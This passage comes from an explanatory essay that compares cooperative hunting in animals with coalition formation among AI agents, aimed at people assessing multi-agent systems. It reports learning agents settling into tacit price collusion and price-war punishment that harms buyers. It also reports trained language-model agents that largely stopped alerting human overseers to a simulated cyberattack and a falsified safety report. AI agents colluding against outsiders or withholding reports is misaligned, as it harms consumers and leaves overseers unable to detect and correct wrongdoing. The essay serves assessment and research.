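| Drove or chased the prey | 181 | 24.2 |

Drivers and chasers who caught nothing ate no more than animals that only watched. Boesch infers that the group rewards contributions to the capture and ignores effort alone, which would also stop an animal from pretending to hunt. Chasers do better on average than the last row suggests, because they sometimes make the catch and are then counted in the first row. Age could also explain why ambushers got more meat. Only males over 30 routinely climbed the tree in advance, and Samuni and colleagues found that older chimpanzees got meat more often whether or not they had hunted. Boesch's analysis did not include age.

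### Begging, closeness and keen hunters

A chimpanzee with a carcass may give meat to whoever pesters it most. At Gombe, begging slows the owner's eating, and handing over a piece brings some relief. At Taï, however, Samuni and colleagues found no significant difference in how long hunters and bystanders begged, and both harassed the owner in 18% of begging bouts.

Distance is harder to rule out, because a hunter may eat more simply by being close when the monkey dies. Samuni and colleagues reply that bystanders follow the hunt from the ground and often reach the carcass first, but they did not include distance in their model. John, Duguid and colleagues (2019), in *How chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) share the spoils with collaborators and bystanders*, tested the effect of distance with 13 chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Uganda. Three animals at a time faced a platform holding half a watermelon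 or papaya, which two of them had to pull in together. Whoever got the fruit kept most of it. The helper ate no more than the third animal, who had done nothing. How much each animal ate depended on how close it was when the fruit came within reach. Helpers begged more, and there was a hint that begging got them more fruit.

Pulling a rope is much less work than chasing monkeys through the canopy, so the owners may have felt little need to keep their helpers willing. But the experiment shows that hunters could eat better without anyone intending to reward them. The owner's motive hardly matters for predicting who will join, because if hunters get more meat just by being closer to it, they still have a reason to hunt. It becomes important when circumstances change, for example if bystanders find a way to wait nearer the kill.

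In *Economic profitability of social predation among wild chimpanzees* (2008), Gilby, Eberly and Wrangham give a different account of why chimpanzees hunt in groups. They used long-term records from Kanyawara, Uganda, where researchers followed 11 adult males for more than a decade, according to Harvard Gazette's *Chimpanzees have top guns on hunts* (2008). They found no evidence of collaboration. In the largest parties, males that did not hunt were as likely to get meat as those that did. Two males consistently hunted at high rates, and hunts rarely happened without them.

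These "impact hunters" seem to make hunting easier for everyone else. Male colobus monkeys mob and attack the first chimpanzee to climb towards them, which gives a second chimpanzee a better chance of making a kill. *When cooperation begets cooperation* (McAuliffe, Wrangham and colleagues, 2015) cites figures from Kanyawara in which the chance of a hunt rises from under 5% with two males present to about 40% with ten. If every male decided independently and with the same probability, ten males would start a hunt less than 23% of the time. A larger party is more likely to include a keen hunter, who can bring in several reluctant ones.

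*Impact hunters catalyse cooperative hunting in two wild chimpanzee communities* (2015) extended the analysis to 70 years of data from three communities. It identified five impact hunters in two of them, who hunted first more often than expected by chance. Hunting rates fell in one community after an impact hunter died, and in the other after one mostly stopped hunting. These two declines could be coincidence, but they are the closest thing to an experiment in the field data. ASU Now's *Chaos or collaboration?* (2015) sums up the strategy as "every chimpanzee for himself". The third community had no impact hunters, and hunts there were more likely when more females were present.

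Someone assessing AI agents can run this experiment properly by removing the agent that usually acts first. If the others then stop, the coalition depends on that agent, even though it may contribute little to the success of each attempt.

The 2008 study also offers an explanation for why chimpanzees hunt when idlers eat as often. Chimpanzees live mostly on plants, and meat supplies nutrients that plants lack, so even a scrap is worth having. If most of a carcass's value is in the first mouthful, each of ten chimpanzees sharing it gets far more than a tenth of the benefit of eating it alone.

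### Partners of another species

Kinship could keep a group hunting even when the split is unfair, because an animal that helps its relatives eat helps pass on the genes it shares with them. But kinship doesn't seem to explain the group hunting at Taï. Boesch and colleagues found that males there were on average almost unrelated, and that similar rank predicted who hunted with whom but relatedness did not.

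Kinship could explain sharing in the spider *Australomisidia ergandros*, whose young live with their siblings. In *Male cooperation improves their own and kin-group productivity in a group-foraging spider*, Parthasarathy, Dumke and colleagues (2023) sorted young spiders into groups that contained only habitual sharers or only "defectors", which mostly ate what others caught. Over the next 24 days, 11 of 45 defectors died, compared with 3 of 45 sharers, so free riding had benefited the defectors only while they had sharers to exploit. Without sharers, the defectors did hunt, making 21 successful attacks to the sharers' 27, but they were slower to attack.

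Kinship can't explain cooperation between species. In the Red Sea, groupers hunt in open water, so small fish hide from them in the reef. Giant moray eels hunt inside the reef, so the best escape from them is open water. When both predators arrive together, neither refuge is safe. For *Interspecific Communicative and Coordinated Hunting between Groupers and Giant Moray Eels* (2006), Bshary, Hohner and colleagues watched 14 groupers for a total of 406 hours. A grouper that wants a partner visits a resting moray and shakes its head rapidly, a few centimetres from the eel's face. A joint hunt followed 70 of 120 such signals, but only 11 of 38 visits without one. Six groupers that had just eaten a fish did not signal to a moray in the next two hours.

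Groupers caught 0.19 fish an hour when hunting with a moray and 0.04 without one. These rates are based on only 16 catches, six of them with a moray, but the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Morays caught five fish in just under 14 hours of joint hunting, during the day, when they otherwise rest.

Whichever predator catches the fish swallows it whole, at once. In almost 32 hours of association, Bshary and colleagues never saw one partner attack the other. They propose that this is what makes the partnership possible. A hyena and a leopard might also catch more together, but afterwards there would be a carcass on the ground, and the stronger animal could keep the weaker one away from it. When there is nothing left to fight over, neither partner has to trust the other to share. Each only needs a better chance of its own catch. (By the break-even rule, their combined catch still has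 to be at least twice what a lone hunter gets before both can gain.)

This remains a hypothesis, since nobody has compared many pairs of species. Badgers and coyotes, which also hunt together, seem to fit it, because a ground squirrel feeds only one of them. If it is right, agents built by rival companies for unrelated purposes could work together against an outsider without agreeing on how to divide the gains, as long as each keeps what it gets.

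Octopuses hunt with several kinds of fish at once, and some of the fish contribute little. *Multidimensional social influence drives leadership and composition-dependent success in octopus–fish hunting groups* (Sampaio, Sridhar and colleagues, 2024) used underwater video to reconstruct the animals' movements in 13 hunts. Goatfish scouted ahead and led the group to new places, while the octopus mostly determined whether and when the group moved on. Blacktip groupers, which sit and wait for prey, seldom led. When blue goatfish, the main scouts, were absent, the octopus and another goatfish species tried to lead more often, but the blacktips did not.

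The octopus punched blacktips more than any other fish. A punch is a sudden thrust of one arm that drives the fish to the edge of the group or out of it. Punches were rarer when blue goatfish were present and when the group covered more ground. The pattern fits punishment of free riders, but the octopus might instead be hitting whichever fish loiters near its food, and these results don't show that a punched blacktip then works harder.

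The octopus gains from hunting with some species of fish. Alone, it threw its web over about 7.6 patches of reef per 100 seconds and held it there for 4.6 seconds each time. With blue goatfish, it threw its web only 2.4 times per 100 seconds but held it for 13.8 seconds. Sampaio and colleagues could not see what the octopus ate, but in a field experiment it held its web longer over structures that contained food, so longer holds probably mean more catches. Its hunting with blacktips did not differ significantly from its hunting alone.

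Punishment can sustain a coalition that an equal split would otherwise undermine. In the two-animal example, idling beats hunting by only 2, so hunting becomes the better choice if idlers face any larger penalty or are driven away from the meat more than one time in five. But two hunters who split the prize still keep only 8 each, compared with 10 for hunting alone, so a member that is free to leave would do better to leave. An AI system has the octopus's power to punish if one agent assigns the work and can cut off those that contribute nothing.

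### When the reward need not be split

A carcass is a divided reward, meaning one fixed prize that the members split. A training program can instead add the same number to every agent's score. Under this duplicated reward, each member gets the full 100 whenever anyone succeeds. The idler's expected reward is now 20, since its partner succeeds 20% of the time. If the idler also hunts, its expected reward is 36, minus 10 deducted for hunting, or 26. It therefore does better by hunting, which raises the prey's risk from 20% to 36%, although the hunters' skill and the deduction for hunting have not changed.

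Duplicating the reward removes the division by *n* from Packer and Ruttan's condition, so the *n*th member weighs its cost against the whole expected gain from its help:

(*Hₙ* − *Hₙ₋₁*) × *V* > *c*.

The break-even rule loosens in the same way. If every member gets the full reward, and the cost of hunting is the same in a group as alone, a group is worth joining if it improves at all on the solo success rate. Sharing one carcass no longer limits the size of the coalition.

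The cost of effort still limits how many hunters join. With a duplicated reward, a third hunter adds 12.8 to its own return and a fourth adds 10.2, so both join. A fifth would add 8.2, which is less than its cost, so it idles. Four hunters catch the prey 59% of the time, whereas under an equal split a lone hunter would get no help and succeed 20% of the time. If the reward ignores an agent's time and computing, even the fifth has no reason to idle. Ignoring these costs also weakens the protection from dividing the reward, because the second hunter in the original example would join at any cost below 8, despite having to share.

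A designer who wants a hard-working team has good reason to give each agent the full reward instead of a share, because this discourages idling. But if the team's success harms an outsider, idling is one of the things that protect the outsider, and rewarding every agent in full removes that protection.

### Sharing rules in AI systems

An assessor should find out what each agent receives when the group succeeds and what it would have received if it had done nothing. The table gives both for the second agent, whose partner is already hunting. As before, each agent has a 20% chance of success, the prize is 100 and hunting costs 10. For the individual rule, I assume that the two agents are equally likely to get the prize when both succeed.

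| Reward rule | If it hunts | If it idles | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual: only the agent that makes the catch is paid | 8 | 0 | Hunt |
| Divided: the two split one prize | 8 | 10 | Idle |
| Duplicated: each gets the full prize | 26 | 20 | Hunt |
| Relative: own result after costs, minus the partner's | 0 | −10 | Hunt |

Three of the rules make the second agent hunt, but they differ in whether it has any reason to help its partner.

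- *Individual*: a pricing program that a shop trains on its own profit is an example. Idling earns nothing, and an agent helps another only when that improves its own result, as with the grouper and the moray. This doesn't rule out collusion, because two sellers can each make more profit when both charge more.
- *Divided*: agents that compete for a fixed bounty and split it fall under this rule. Expect small coalitions, idle members and disputes over shares, unless some member can punish idlers or the task is too hard to do alone.
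- *Duplicated*: this is the usual rule when developers train agents as a team. Expect larger coalitions and more willingness to take a supporting role, since an agent that blocks an exit gets as much as the one that makes the catch. Some agents may still idle if effort is costly or if their help adds little.
- *Relative to peers*: tournaments and rankings work this way. With two agents, one's gain is exactly the other's loss, so no joint action against an outsider can benefit both. With three or more, some can gain by ganging up on another, and any agent can gain by sabotaging a rival.

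The label on a reward can be misleading about how the gains are divided. Several language-model agents given the same instruction, such as getting a piece of software to work, may have no numerical reward while they run. But if each treats the goal as met no matter which agent meets it, their situation resembles a duplicated reward, and their effort usually isn't counted against them. Agents that earn separate scores may face a divided reward if they draw on one fixed budget. The assessor therefore has to trace what changes for each agent after a success, both in training and in use, because a model may carry habits from one reward rule into a setting with another.

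## Testing whether agents trained by reward learn to join

Agents may never learn to act jointly, even when their rewards make joint action worthwhile. Reinforcement learning strengthens behaviour an agent has already tried, and several agents may have to try a joint strategy at the same time before any of them earns more from it. An assessor can therefore use the rewards to work out what a coalition would gain, but not whether training will produce one.

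### Simulated predators and prey

In *Collaborative hunting in artificial agents with deep reinforcement learning*, Kazushi Tsutsui and colleagues trained one, two or three predators to catch a prey in a square arena. Predators and prey were discs that, ten times a second, could accelerate in one of 12 directions or do nothing. A hunt lasted up to 30 seconds. A predator gained 1 point for a catch and lost 1 for leaving the arena. The prey lost 1 point for being caught or for leaving the arena. Neither predators nor prey lost points for moving.

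Every agent, including the prey, had its own neural network and learned over a million hunts. Each treated the others as part of its environment, an approach researchers call independent learning. A predator received the positions and velocities of the other agents but had no channel for messages and no built-in way to model the others' intentions.

The predators' acceleration was 120%, 100% or 80% of the prey's. With two or three predators, Tsutsui and colleagues also compared an individual reward, where only the predator that made the catch scored, with a shared reward, where all of them did. This gave five combinations of predator number and reward at each acceleration, or 15 conditions. Although they describe the shared reward as food sharing, every predator got the full point, so the reward was duplicated, not divided.

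A divided reward might have given similar results, because moving carried no penalty and a predator had no reason to idle. For the same reason, the experiment can't show whether predators would free ride if hunting were penalized. The arena also contained nothing else worth pursuing, so the predators never had to give up a safe reward to join a hunt.

A lone predator at least as fast as the prey succeeded in 99% of hunts, so it hardly needed help. A slow predator rarely succeeded alone, and each additional predator raised the success rate. Groups of slow predators also beat the independent-hunter baseline in every condition except the one with two predators and individual rewards.

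The predators' movements show how they did it. Tsutsui and colleagues mapped where each slow predator spent its time and correlated that map with the same map for the prey. A predator that follows the prey everywhere has a correlation close to 1, as the lone predator did at 0.95. One that waits somewhere else has a correlation close to 0.

| Reward | Two predators | Three predators |
|---|---|---|
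| Individual | 0.83 and 0.78 | 0.41, 0.56 and 0.45 |
| Shared | 0.65 and 0.01 | 0.17, 0.54 and 0.03 |

Both members of a pair chased the prey when they were rewarded individually, but when they shared a reward, one chased while the other took a different route and blocked the prey's escape. This division of roles would count as collaboration on the Boesches' scale.

Three predators, however, caught the prey about as often with individual rewards as with a shared one. In the journal's published reviews of *Collaborative hunting in artificial agents with deep reinforcement learning*, one reviewer called this a significant problem and found it hard to see how "cooperation" could apply without a shared reward. Tsutsui and colleagues replied that groupers and morays also hunt together without sharing. They added that individually rewarded predators sometimes trapped the prey against the edge of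 the arena or in the path of another predator's chase. Whether or not this counts as cooperation, an assessor can't assume that individual rewards protect an outsider once enough agents are after it.

The evidence has some weaknesses. The study's ten random seeds are ten sets of starting positions for testing the trained agents, not ten training runs, so its very small error bars don't show how often a second training run would produce a blocker. The prey also trained alongside the predators in each condition, so a pair faced a different prey from the one that had learned to escape a lone predator. And the study counted a hunt as successful if the prey fled the arena, although predators earned no reward for that in training.

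A test with human players removes one of these problems. Ten men steered the prey with a joystick against the slow predators, for 50 hunts in each of the five conditions. Success again rose with the number of predators, although the predators had never trained against people. But in these unfamiliar situations the lone predator sometimes behaved oddly, such as by staying in one place, and groups rarely did, so part of the groups' advantage may come from a fault in the lone predator. People were easier to catch than the trained prey.

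The strategy can be very simple. Tsutsui and colleagues hand-coded a pair of predators that chose between chasing, taking a shortcut and lying in wait based on a few distances, and the pair behaved much like the trained one. After reviewers pointed out that the trained networks might still contain an implicit model of the other agents, Tsutsui and colleagues narrowed their claim to say that collaboration doesn't require an explicit mechanism for inferring mental states. If an assessor finds no plan or message in the agents' records, that is therefore weak evidence that the agents are acting separately.

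### Wolfpack and the difficulty of joint hunting

*Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) describes an older experiment, Wolfpack, in which two wolves chased a prey around a grid and the rules rewarded them for hunting together. When either wolf touched the prey, every wolf within a set distance, the capture radius, received a reward. Each wolf's reward was larger if both were in range than if only the catcher was. The rationale was that scavengers might take a carcass from a lone wolf, while two wolves could guard it. The game had no scavengers, though, and one wolf could catch the prey unaided.

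The wolves were also independent learners. They hunted together more often when the team reward was larger relative to the lone reward and when the capture radius was wider. In some cases they met first and then went after the prey, and in others one wolf found the prey and waited beside it for its partner.

Leibo and colleagues then changed the agents instead of the game. Wolves with larger neural networks hunted together more. A wolf can learn to hunt alone while ignoring its partner, but hunting together requires adjusting to the partner's position, which takes more capacity. Wolves also hunted together more when they had a larger store of past experience to learn from.

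Leibo, Lanctot and colleagues (2017) conclude in *Understanding Agent Cooperation* that more capable agents may cooperate more or less, depending on the situation. In a companion game, Gathering, two agents picked apples and could fire a beam that removed the other for a while. Agents with larger networks attacked each other more, because aiming at a moving rival is harder to learn than picking apples. A simple explanation for the results of both games is that larger networks help agents learn whichever profitable strategy is harder to carry out.

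When a coalition against an outsider is profitable but difficult, weak agents' failure to form one is weak evidence of what stronger agents with the same rewards would do. The standard networks in these games had only two hidden layers of 32 units, so the result indicates the direction of the effect but not its size in a modern model.

### Why agents miss a joint strategy

In Skyrms's stag hunt, hunting is the better choice only if the partner hunts more than 75% of the time. Two learners that start by choosing at random hunt less often than that. As each shifts towards gathering berries, hunting becomes even less rewarding for the other, and both end up gathering without ever experiencing how rewarding a reliable partnership would be.

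Suppose the training program duplicates the reward by crediting each player with the pair's total, which is 8 if both hunt, 6 if both gather and 3 if only one hunts. Against a partner that hunts half the time, hunting now earns 5.5 on average and gathering 4.5, so the same two learners shift towards the hunt. Hunting is now the better choice if the partner hunts more than 37.5% of the time, down from 75%. Crediting every agent with the full reward therefore makes a coalition easier to discover, as well as discouraging its members from idling.

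Learners also undervalue a good strategy when their partner makes mistakes, a problem called relative overgeneralisation. In a small grid game in *Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the best meeting place carries a penalty of 10 if the partner strays from it, and a worse meeting place penalises straying less. Ordinary learners often settle on the worse place because they average over everything the partner does while it is still learning. Learners that give extra weight to good outcomes are more likely to reach the best place.

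An agent's aversion to risk can determine whether it learns to join. *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) trained pairs of agents on a multi-step stag hunt. Pairs with little aversion to risk learned to hunt the stag and earned nearly 60 between them, while strongly risk-averse pairs hunted hare and earned about 20. The stag hunters did much worse when their partner began to behave erratically. A developer who wants dependable agents may therefore make them risk-averse, which also prevents risky coalitions, without having considered outsiders. *The Price of Paranoia* (2026) makes the opposite adjustment. It starts from a stag hunt where a player needs to be 70% sure that its partner will hunt the stag, and lowers that threshold by making the learners seek risk.

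Exploration is a separate obstacle. Late in training, the predators in Tsutsui and colleagues' study chose at random among 13 actions 10% of the time. If a trap required both members of a pair to try one particular new action at the same moment, they would do so by chance about once in 17,000 steps. Two such moments in a row would occur about once in 290 million steps, and training lasted at most 300 million. The predators succeeded because pursuit doesn't require such exact coordination. Many positions help to block an exit, and even a clumsy block produces some catches to learn from.

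*Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (Tran and Yu, 2026) shows that training can miss a profitable strategy almost entirely. Tran and Yu trained a small language model to set prices against a scripted rival that undercut it in about half of all periods. A short price war would have stopped the rival from undercutting for ten periods and earned the model more overall. This kind of punishment holds a cartel together. In each of nine training runs, the model responded to the rival's cuts roughly 40,000 times but started a price war only 5 to 23 times, too few to learn from. It learned to match the cuts instead.

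Tran and Yu then replaced one answer in ten with a price war during training, and the model learned to start price wars itself in all four runs. In three runs, it started them only in situations like those where Tran and Yu had forced one. Much simpler sellers that tried every price also discovered the price war in 49 of 50 runs, but they needed 30 times as much experience. An agent that fails to find a profitable strategy may therefore find it if someone trains it for longer or on examples that contain the strategy.

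Whether agents learn to collude also depends on the learning rule. Nisan and Zerah (2026), in *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude*, prove that a broad class of learners will not collude in a standard pricing market, though some learners outside the class can. Roughly, a strategy is dominated if another does better whatever the other players do. Learners in the class almost never end up playing strategies that would be eliminated by repeatedly removing dominated ones. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, this rules out mutual silence. But neither choice in the stag hunt is dominated, so the theorem does not rule out agents learning to hunt the stag together. It is reassuring only for games where each member of the coalition would gain by deserting.

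Agents are also more likely to reach a joint outcome if they keep meeting the same partner. Arslan, Kim and Xiao (2026), in *Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents*, randomly assigned simulated sellers either to one lasting partner or to changing ones. Keeping the same partner raised profits by 27% of the gap between the competitive and the monopoly level, and the effect was positive in all 20 comparisons. Prices rose by as much when sellers could not see what their rival charged and so could not punish a price cut, although Arslan and colleagues had not planned that analysis. This may be because two learners who meet constantly have their good periods together, and both come to overrate whatever they were charging at the time. The result depended on the learning method. A language model trained only by adjusting its choices directly towards higher reward never reached a collusive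 outcome, but one with an added table of estimated values for each price did.

### A language model trained on one collective reward

An agent can't tell from a duplicated reward whether its own actions helped, which is a drawback for the designer. *SocialJax* (2025), a set of test games, notes that agents then have trouble identifying which of their actions earned the reward, and that some let the others do the work. Until recently it was unclear whether large language models could learn from such a reward.

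Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) found in *Avalon-M1* that agents trained by reward can learn to join in. They trained a model with 120 billion parameters to act as a small organisation, in which one agent plays the chief executive and hires up to eight specialists. The agents write on a message board and work on shared files. All run on the same model, and training gives every action by every agent the same credit, based on the total reward. Among runs with at least two specialists, the share in which a specialist planned or offered to help a teammate rose from 10% early in training to nearly 60% near the end. The agents also learned to divide the work, and in software projects the share of hires given a leading role rose from about 1% to 11%.

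The model did not become more willing to join coalitions in general. Zarov and colleagues tested it on a stag hunt that was not part of its training, in which at least six of eight agents had to choose stag for the group to succeed, and choosing hare guaranteed 4 tokens. The share of agents choosing stag fell from 98% to 56% during training. Groups succeeded in almost all of the three rounds at the start of training and in about half by the end. In their written reasoning, agents cited the safety of the guaranteed payoff more often, but openly selfish reasoning did not increase.

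In a game where agents could contribute to a common fund, they contributed 94 to 97% of what they had throughout training if they could punish one another. Without punishment, they contributed 81% halfway through training, but this fell to 31% before recovering to about half. A team trained on a collective reward may therefore cooperate well on its usual work and poorly where cooperation depends on trust, so an assessor has to test it on the kind of joint action that would harm the outsider.

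The effects on outsiders were mixed. When two teams could spend tokens to harm each other, spending on harm fell from 56% to about 2% and later rose to 10 to 12%. The agents kept most of the tokens they no longer spent on harm or gave them to their own team, and never put more than 1% into a pool that benefited both teams. In three scenarios involving misconduct, agents almost always refused to take part, but in two of them they largely stopped telling the humans in charge. When other agents urged them to join a simulated cyberattack, the share of runs in which any agent alerted the evaluation team fell from 77% to zero. In the third scenario, a falsified safety report, agents told humans less often at first, but the rate later recovered.

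Zarov and colleagues suggest that reporting declined because training never rewarded it. They did not train a comparable model on individual rewards, so the collective reward may not be the cause. Whatever the cause, the decline puts outsiders at greater risk, because a coalition can still harm them if the agents who don't support it keep quiet.

### Giving the outsider weight in the reward

Researchers often change an agent's reward to make it care about others. According to *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026), common methods include penalising an agent for earning more or less than its peers, and adding the others' rewards to its own. These methods count only the other players, so two hunters trained this way would care about each other but not about the stag, which would be worse off.

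Training experiments that vary the weight on an outsider's loss are hard to find. The nearest result is a calculation in *PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) for the case where one agent reviews another's work without evidence. If 87% of the work is good, the extra penalty for approving bad work has to be about 11 times the reward for a correct verdict, and it has to be even larger if the agents become more competent.

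Suppose that in the stag hunt, a penalty takes 0.5 from each hunter whenever they kill the stag. Hunting together still gives each of them 3.5, compared with 3 from gathering, but a hunter now has to be 86% sure that its partner will hunt, instead of 75%, before hunting is worthwhile. An experiment might therefore find that a penalty too small to make joining the coalition worse than acting alone can still stop agents from learning to join, if they start out unsure of each other. The same penalty would have much less effect on agents that already hunt together.

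### Where the comparison with animals breaks down

Natural selection spreads traits that leave more descendants, while training changes a policy to increase a reward its designer chose. Animals also learn from rewards, but selection has shaped what they find rewarding. *Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship* (2025) simulated agents that learned during their lives from rewards whose weights evolved over generations. Predators mostly evolved to find the presence of other predators rewarding, probably because following one another led them to prey. The designer of a software agent can choose whether to give it such a preference.

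The conditions for joining are the same for software agents as for animals, because they depend on what a hunter gains and loses by joining, not on how it came to respond to those gains and losses. But if software agents don't form a coalition, we can't infer that a coalition wouldn't benefit them. If wolves seldom help one another with elk, we have some reason to think that helping doesn't benefit them, since they have had many generations to discover whether it does. Software agents may not have tried yet. The behaviour of the model that Zarov and colleagues trained also changed repeatedly between extremes within 200 training steps, so a test of an early version may not hold for the version people use.

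Kinship is an even less reliable guide. *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors* (2025) builds it into training by adding the other agents' rewards to each agent's own, multiplied by their genetic similarity *h*. An agent then benefits from giving up *c* of its own reward to add *b* to a partner's if *c* < *hb*. For identical copies *h* is 1, so a partner's reward would count as much as the agent's own. But ordinary training contains no such term. If two shops run copies of the same pricing model and each copy is rewarded only for its own shop's profit, their interests conflict as much as those of unrelated models. When Tran and Yu trained copies of one small model against each other, the copies settled close to the competitive price and did not respond to each other's price cuts.

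Copies of a model share its habits, so they can form a coalition without being trained to. The model that had learned to match a cheating rival's price cuts also matched the cuts of its own copy. In seven of nine runs, two copies kept prices well above the competitive level, and in four of those, a seller lost money by cutting its price by 10%. Consistent with this, *Sticky Collusion* (2026) cites earlier findings that simple learning sellers stop colluding when they meet a new rival, because each policy fits the rival it trained with, and that language models from the same family coordinate more successfully than models from different families.

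The designer also decides which agents belong together. In *Hidden Coalitions in Multi-Agent AI* (2026), 12 agents trained in groups defined only by how the experimenters linked their rewards. After 10,000 episodes, the experimenters swapped two agents between groups, which a biologist can't do with relatives. So when judging whether agents will side with one another, it makes sense to look first at how their rewards are linked, and only then at whether they run on the same model.

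The last difference is whether the outsider can learn. The prey in the study by Tsutsui and colleagues learned to escape, as real prey does. Simulated markets often represent buyers only as a demand curve, a formula for how much they buy at each price. These buyers purchase less when prices rise, but they can't learn to search harder for a cheaper seller or complain to a regulator. *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (2026) similarly represents a third party as a function that converts the agents' actions into welfare. A simulated market can show that sellers learn to keep prices high against passive buyers, but it may overstate the harm to buyers who can respond.

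An outsider's defences can also encourage a coalition. Slow predators gained much from companions because the prey was too fast for any of them to catch alone, and wolves kept contributing in larger groups when they hunted bison. An organisation that makes its systems hard for any single agent to break into may suffer fewer successful attacks, but it also gives agents more to gain from working together. It should test those systems against several agents at once, including agents trained as a team.

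## Measuring the harm to buyers in simulated markets

Buyers who follow a fixed demand curve can't retaliate against high prices, but a researcher can calculate exactly what those prices cost them. The usual measure is consumer surplus, which is the most buyers would have paid for what they bought, minus what they paid.

Suppose two shops sell the same product, which costs them nothing to supply, and buyers take 12 − *p* units at a price of *p*. If the shops compete, each undercuts the other until the price reaches 0. Buyers then take 12 units, valuing the first at almost 12 and the last at almost nothing, so their surplus is 12 × 12 / 2 = 72. If the shops act as a monopolist, they choose the price that maximises *p*(12 − *p*), which is 6. They earn 36 between them, and the buyers' surplus falls to 6 × 6 / 2 = 18.

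The buyers have lost 54, but the sellers have gained 36. The other 18 is the value to buyers of the six units they would have bought at a price of 0 but don't buy at a price of 6.

Researchers often report the sellers' side instead. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, use the profit gain,

Δ = (π − π_N) / (π_M − π_N),

where π is the average profit per seller, π_N is the profit at the competitive benchmark and π_M is the profit under monopoly. The competitive benchmark is the outcome we would expect if each seller did the best for itself in a single round, given what the others do. The table converts some profit gains into losses for the buyers in the example.

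| Profit gain | Price | Sellers' gain | Buyers' loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.63 | 7.2 | 7.4 |
| 0.5 | 1.76 | 18 | 19.5 |
| 0.8 | 3.32 | 28.8 | 34.3 |
| 1 | 6 | 36 | 54 |

At a profit gain of 0.8, the price is a little over half the monopoly price. Raising it to the monopoly price adds 7.2 to the sellers' profit and almost 20 to the buyers' loss. Near the monopoly price, the sellers lose nearly as much profit from lost sales as they gain from charging more on the remaining ones, so a further increase hardly changes their profit while buyers keep losing. Two simulations with similar profit gains can therefore harm buyers by very different amounts, so an assessor should calculate the buyers' loss from the prices.

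### Sellers that learn by trial and error

The basic market that Calvano and colleagues simulated has two sellers with slightly different products, each of which costs 1 to supply. The share of potential buyers who choose seller *i* is

*qᵢ* = e^((2 − *pᵢ*)/0.25) / [e^((2 − *p₁*)/0.25) + e^((2 − *p₂*)/0.25) + 1].

The 2 is the quality of the products, the 0.25 is how different they seem to buyers, and the final 1 is the option of buying nothing. A seller that charges slightly more than its rival loses some customers but not all of them, so even competing sellers charge more than their costs. The competitive price is about 1.47 and the monopoly price is about 1.93. Each seller chooses from 15 prices, which run from just below the competitive price to just above the monopoly price.

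Both sellers use Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. Each keeps a table with a row for every state, meaning every pair of prices that the two might have charged in the previous period, and a column for every price it could charge next. That makes 225 × 15 = 3,375 cells. A cell holds the seller's estimate, *Q*(*s*, *a*), of its total present and future profit from charging price *a* in state *s*. After each period, the seller updates the one cell it has just used:

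*Q*(*s*, *a*) ← (1 − α) *Q*(*s*, *a*) + α [π + δ max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′)].

Here π is the profit the seller has just earned, *s*′ is the new state, and max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) is the highest estimate in that state's row. The discount factor δ, set at 0.95, makes later profit count for less than immediate profit. The learning rate α, set at 0.15 in the experiment that Calvano and colleagues examine most closely, determines how quickly new experience replaces old.

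Suppose the estimate for some price is 6.0. The seller charges that price, earns 0.32 and arrives in a state whose best estimate is 6.2. The new experience is worth 0.32 + 0.95 × 6.2 = 6.21, so the estimate rises to 0.85 × 6.0 + 0.15 × 6.21 = 6.03. A seller can also learn from this formula not to undercut its rival. A price cut brings a high profit at once, but if the rival usually cuts its price in response, the next state has low estimates, which lower the estimate for undercutting.

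A seller can only learn about prices it tries, so in period *t* it picks a price at random with probability e^(−β*t*) and otherwise picks the price with the highest estimate. With β at 4 × 10⁻⁶, it chooses at random 67% of the time after 100,000 periods and 2% of the time after a million. A session ends when neither seller's preferred price in any state has changed for 100,000 periods. The sellers exchange no messages, and their programs contain no instruction to cooperate.

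### What the sellers charged and what buyers lost

Calvano and colleagues tried 10,000 combinations of α and β, with 1,000 sessions of each. The average profit gain ranged from 70% to 90%, and was 85% in the experiment described above. In 28% of sessions the sellers settled on the same constant price, in 37% on different constant prices, and in the rest they cycled through several prices.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso repeated the experiment with 1,024 pairs of sellers in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (2026). The average price was about 1.78, two thirds of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price. If both sellers charge this price, the profit gain is about 86%, so the results of the two studies agree, although one measures profits and the other prices.

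Consumer surplus per potential buyer is 0.25 times the natural logarithm of the demand formula's denominator. At a price of 1.78, it is about 0.27 lower than at the competitive price, compared with 0.39 lower under monopoly. The two sellers together gain about 0.20, so buyers lose roughly 1.4 for every 1 that the sellers gain. About 83 in every 100 potential buyers still buy, down from 94 at the competitive price, so most of the harm falls on people who pay more rather than on people who stop buying.

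Changes to the market lowered the profit gain but did not remove it. The gain was 64% with three sellers and 56% with four, although more exploration brought the three-seller figure back to about 75%. (Early experiments with people found that tacit collusion was rare with three sellers and almost absent with four, but later results are more mixed.) When one seller's costs were a quarter of the other's, the gain was 71%. Collusion weakened most when another seller kept entering and leaving the market at random, which brought the gain below 60%.

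### Forcing one seller to undercut

Economists don't usually count high prices alone as collusion. They also look for a scheme of rewards and punishments that gives each seller a reason to keep its price up. Without one, prices may be high only because the sellers' programs haven't learned that undercutting would be more profitable, and a firm would probably replace such a program. If a price cut would start a price war, the firm has no reason to replace its program.

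Calvano and colleagues looked for punishment with an experiment on sellers that had finished learning:

1. Let both sellers settle at their usual prices.
2. Force one of them, for a single period, to charge whatever would earn it the most against the rival's current price.
3. Let both sellers follow their learned policies again, and record what they charge.

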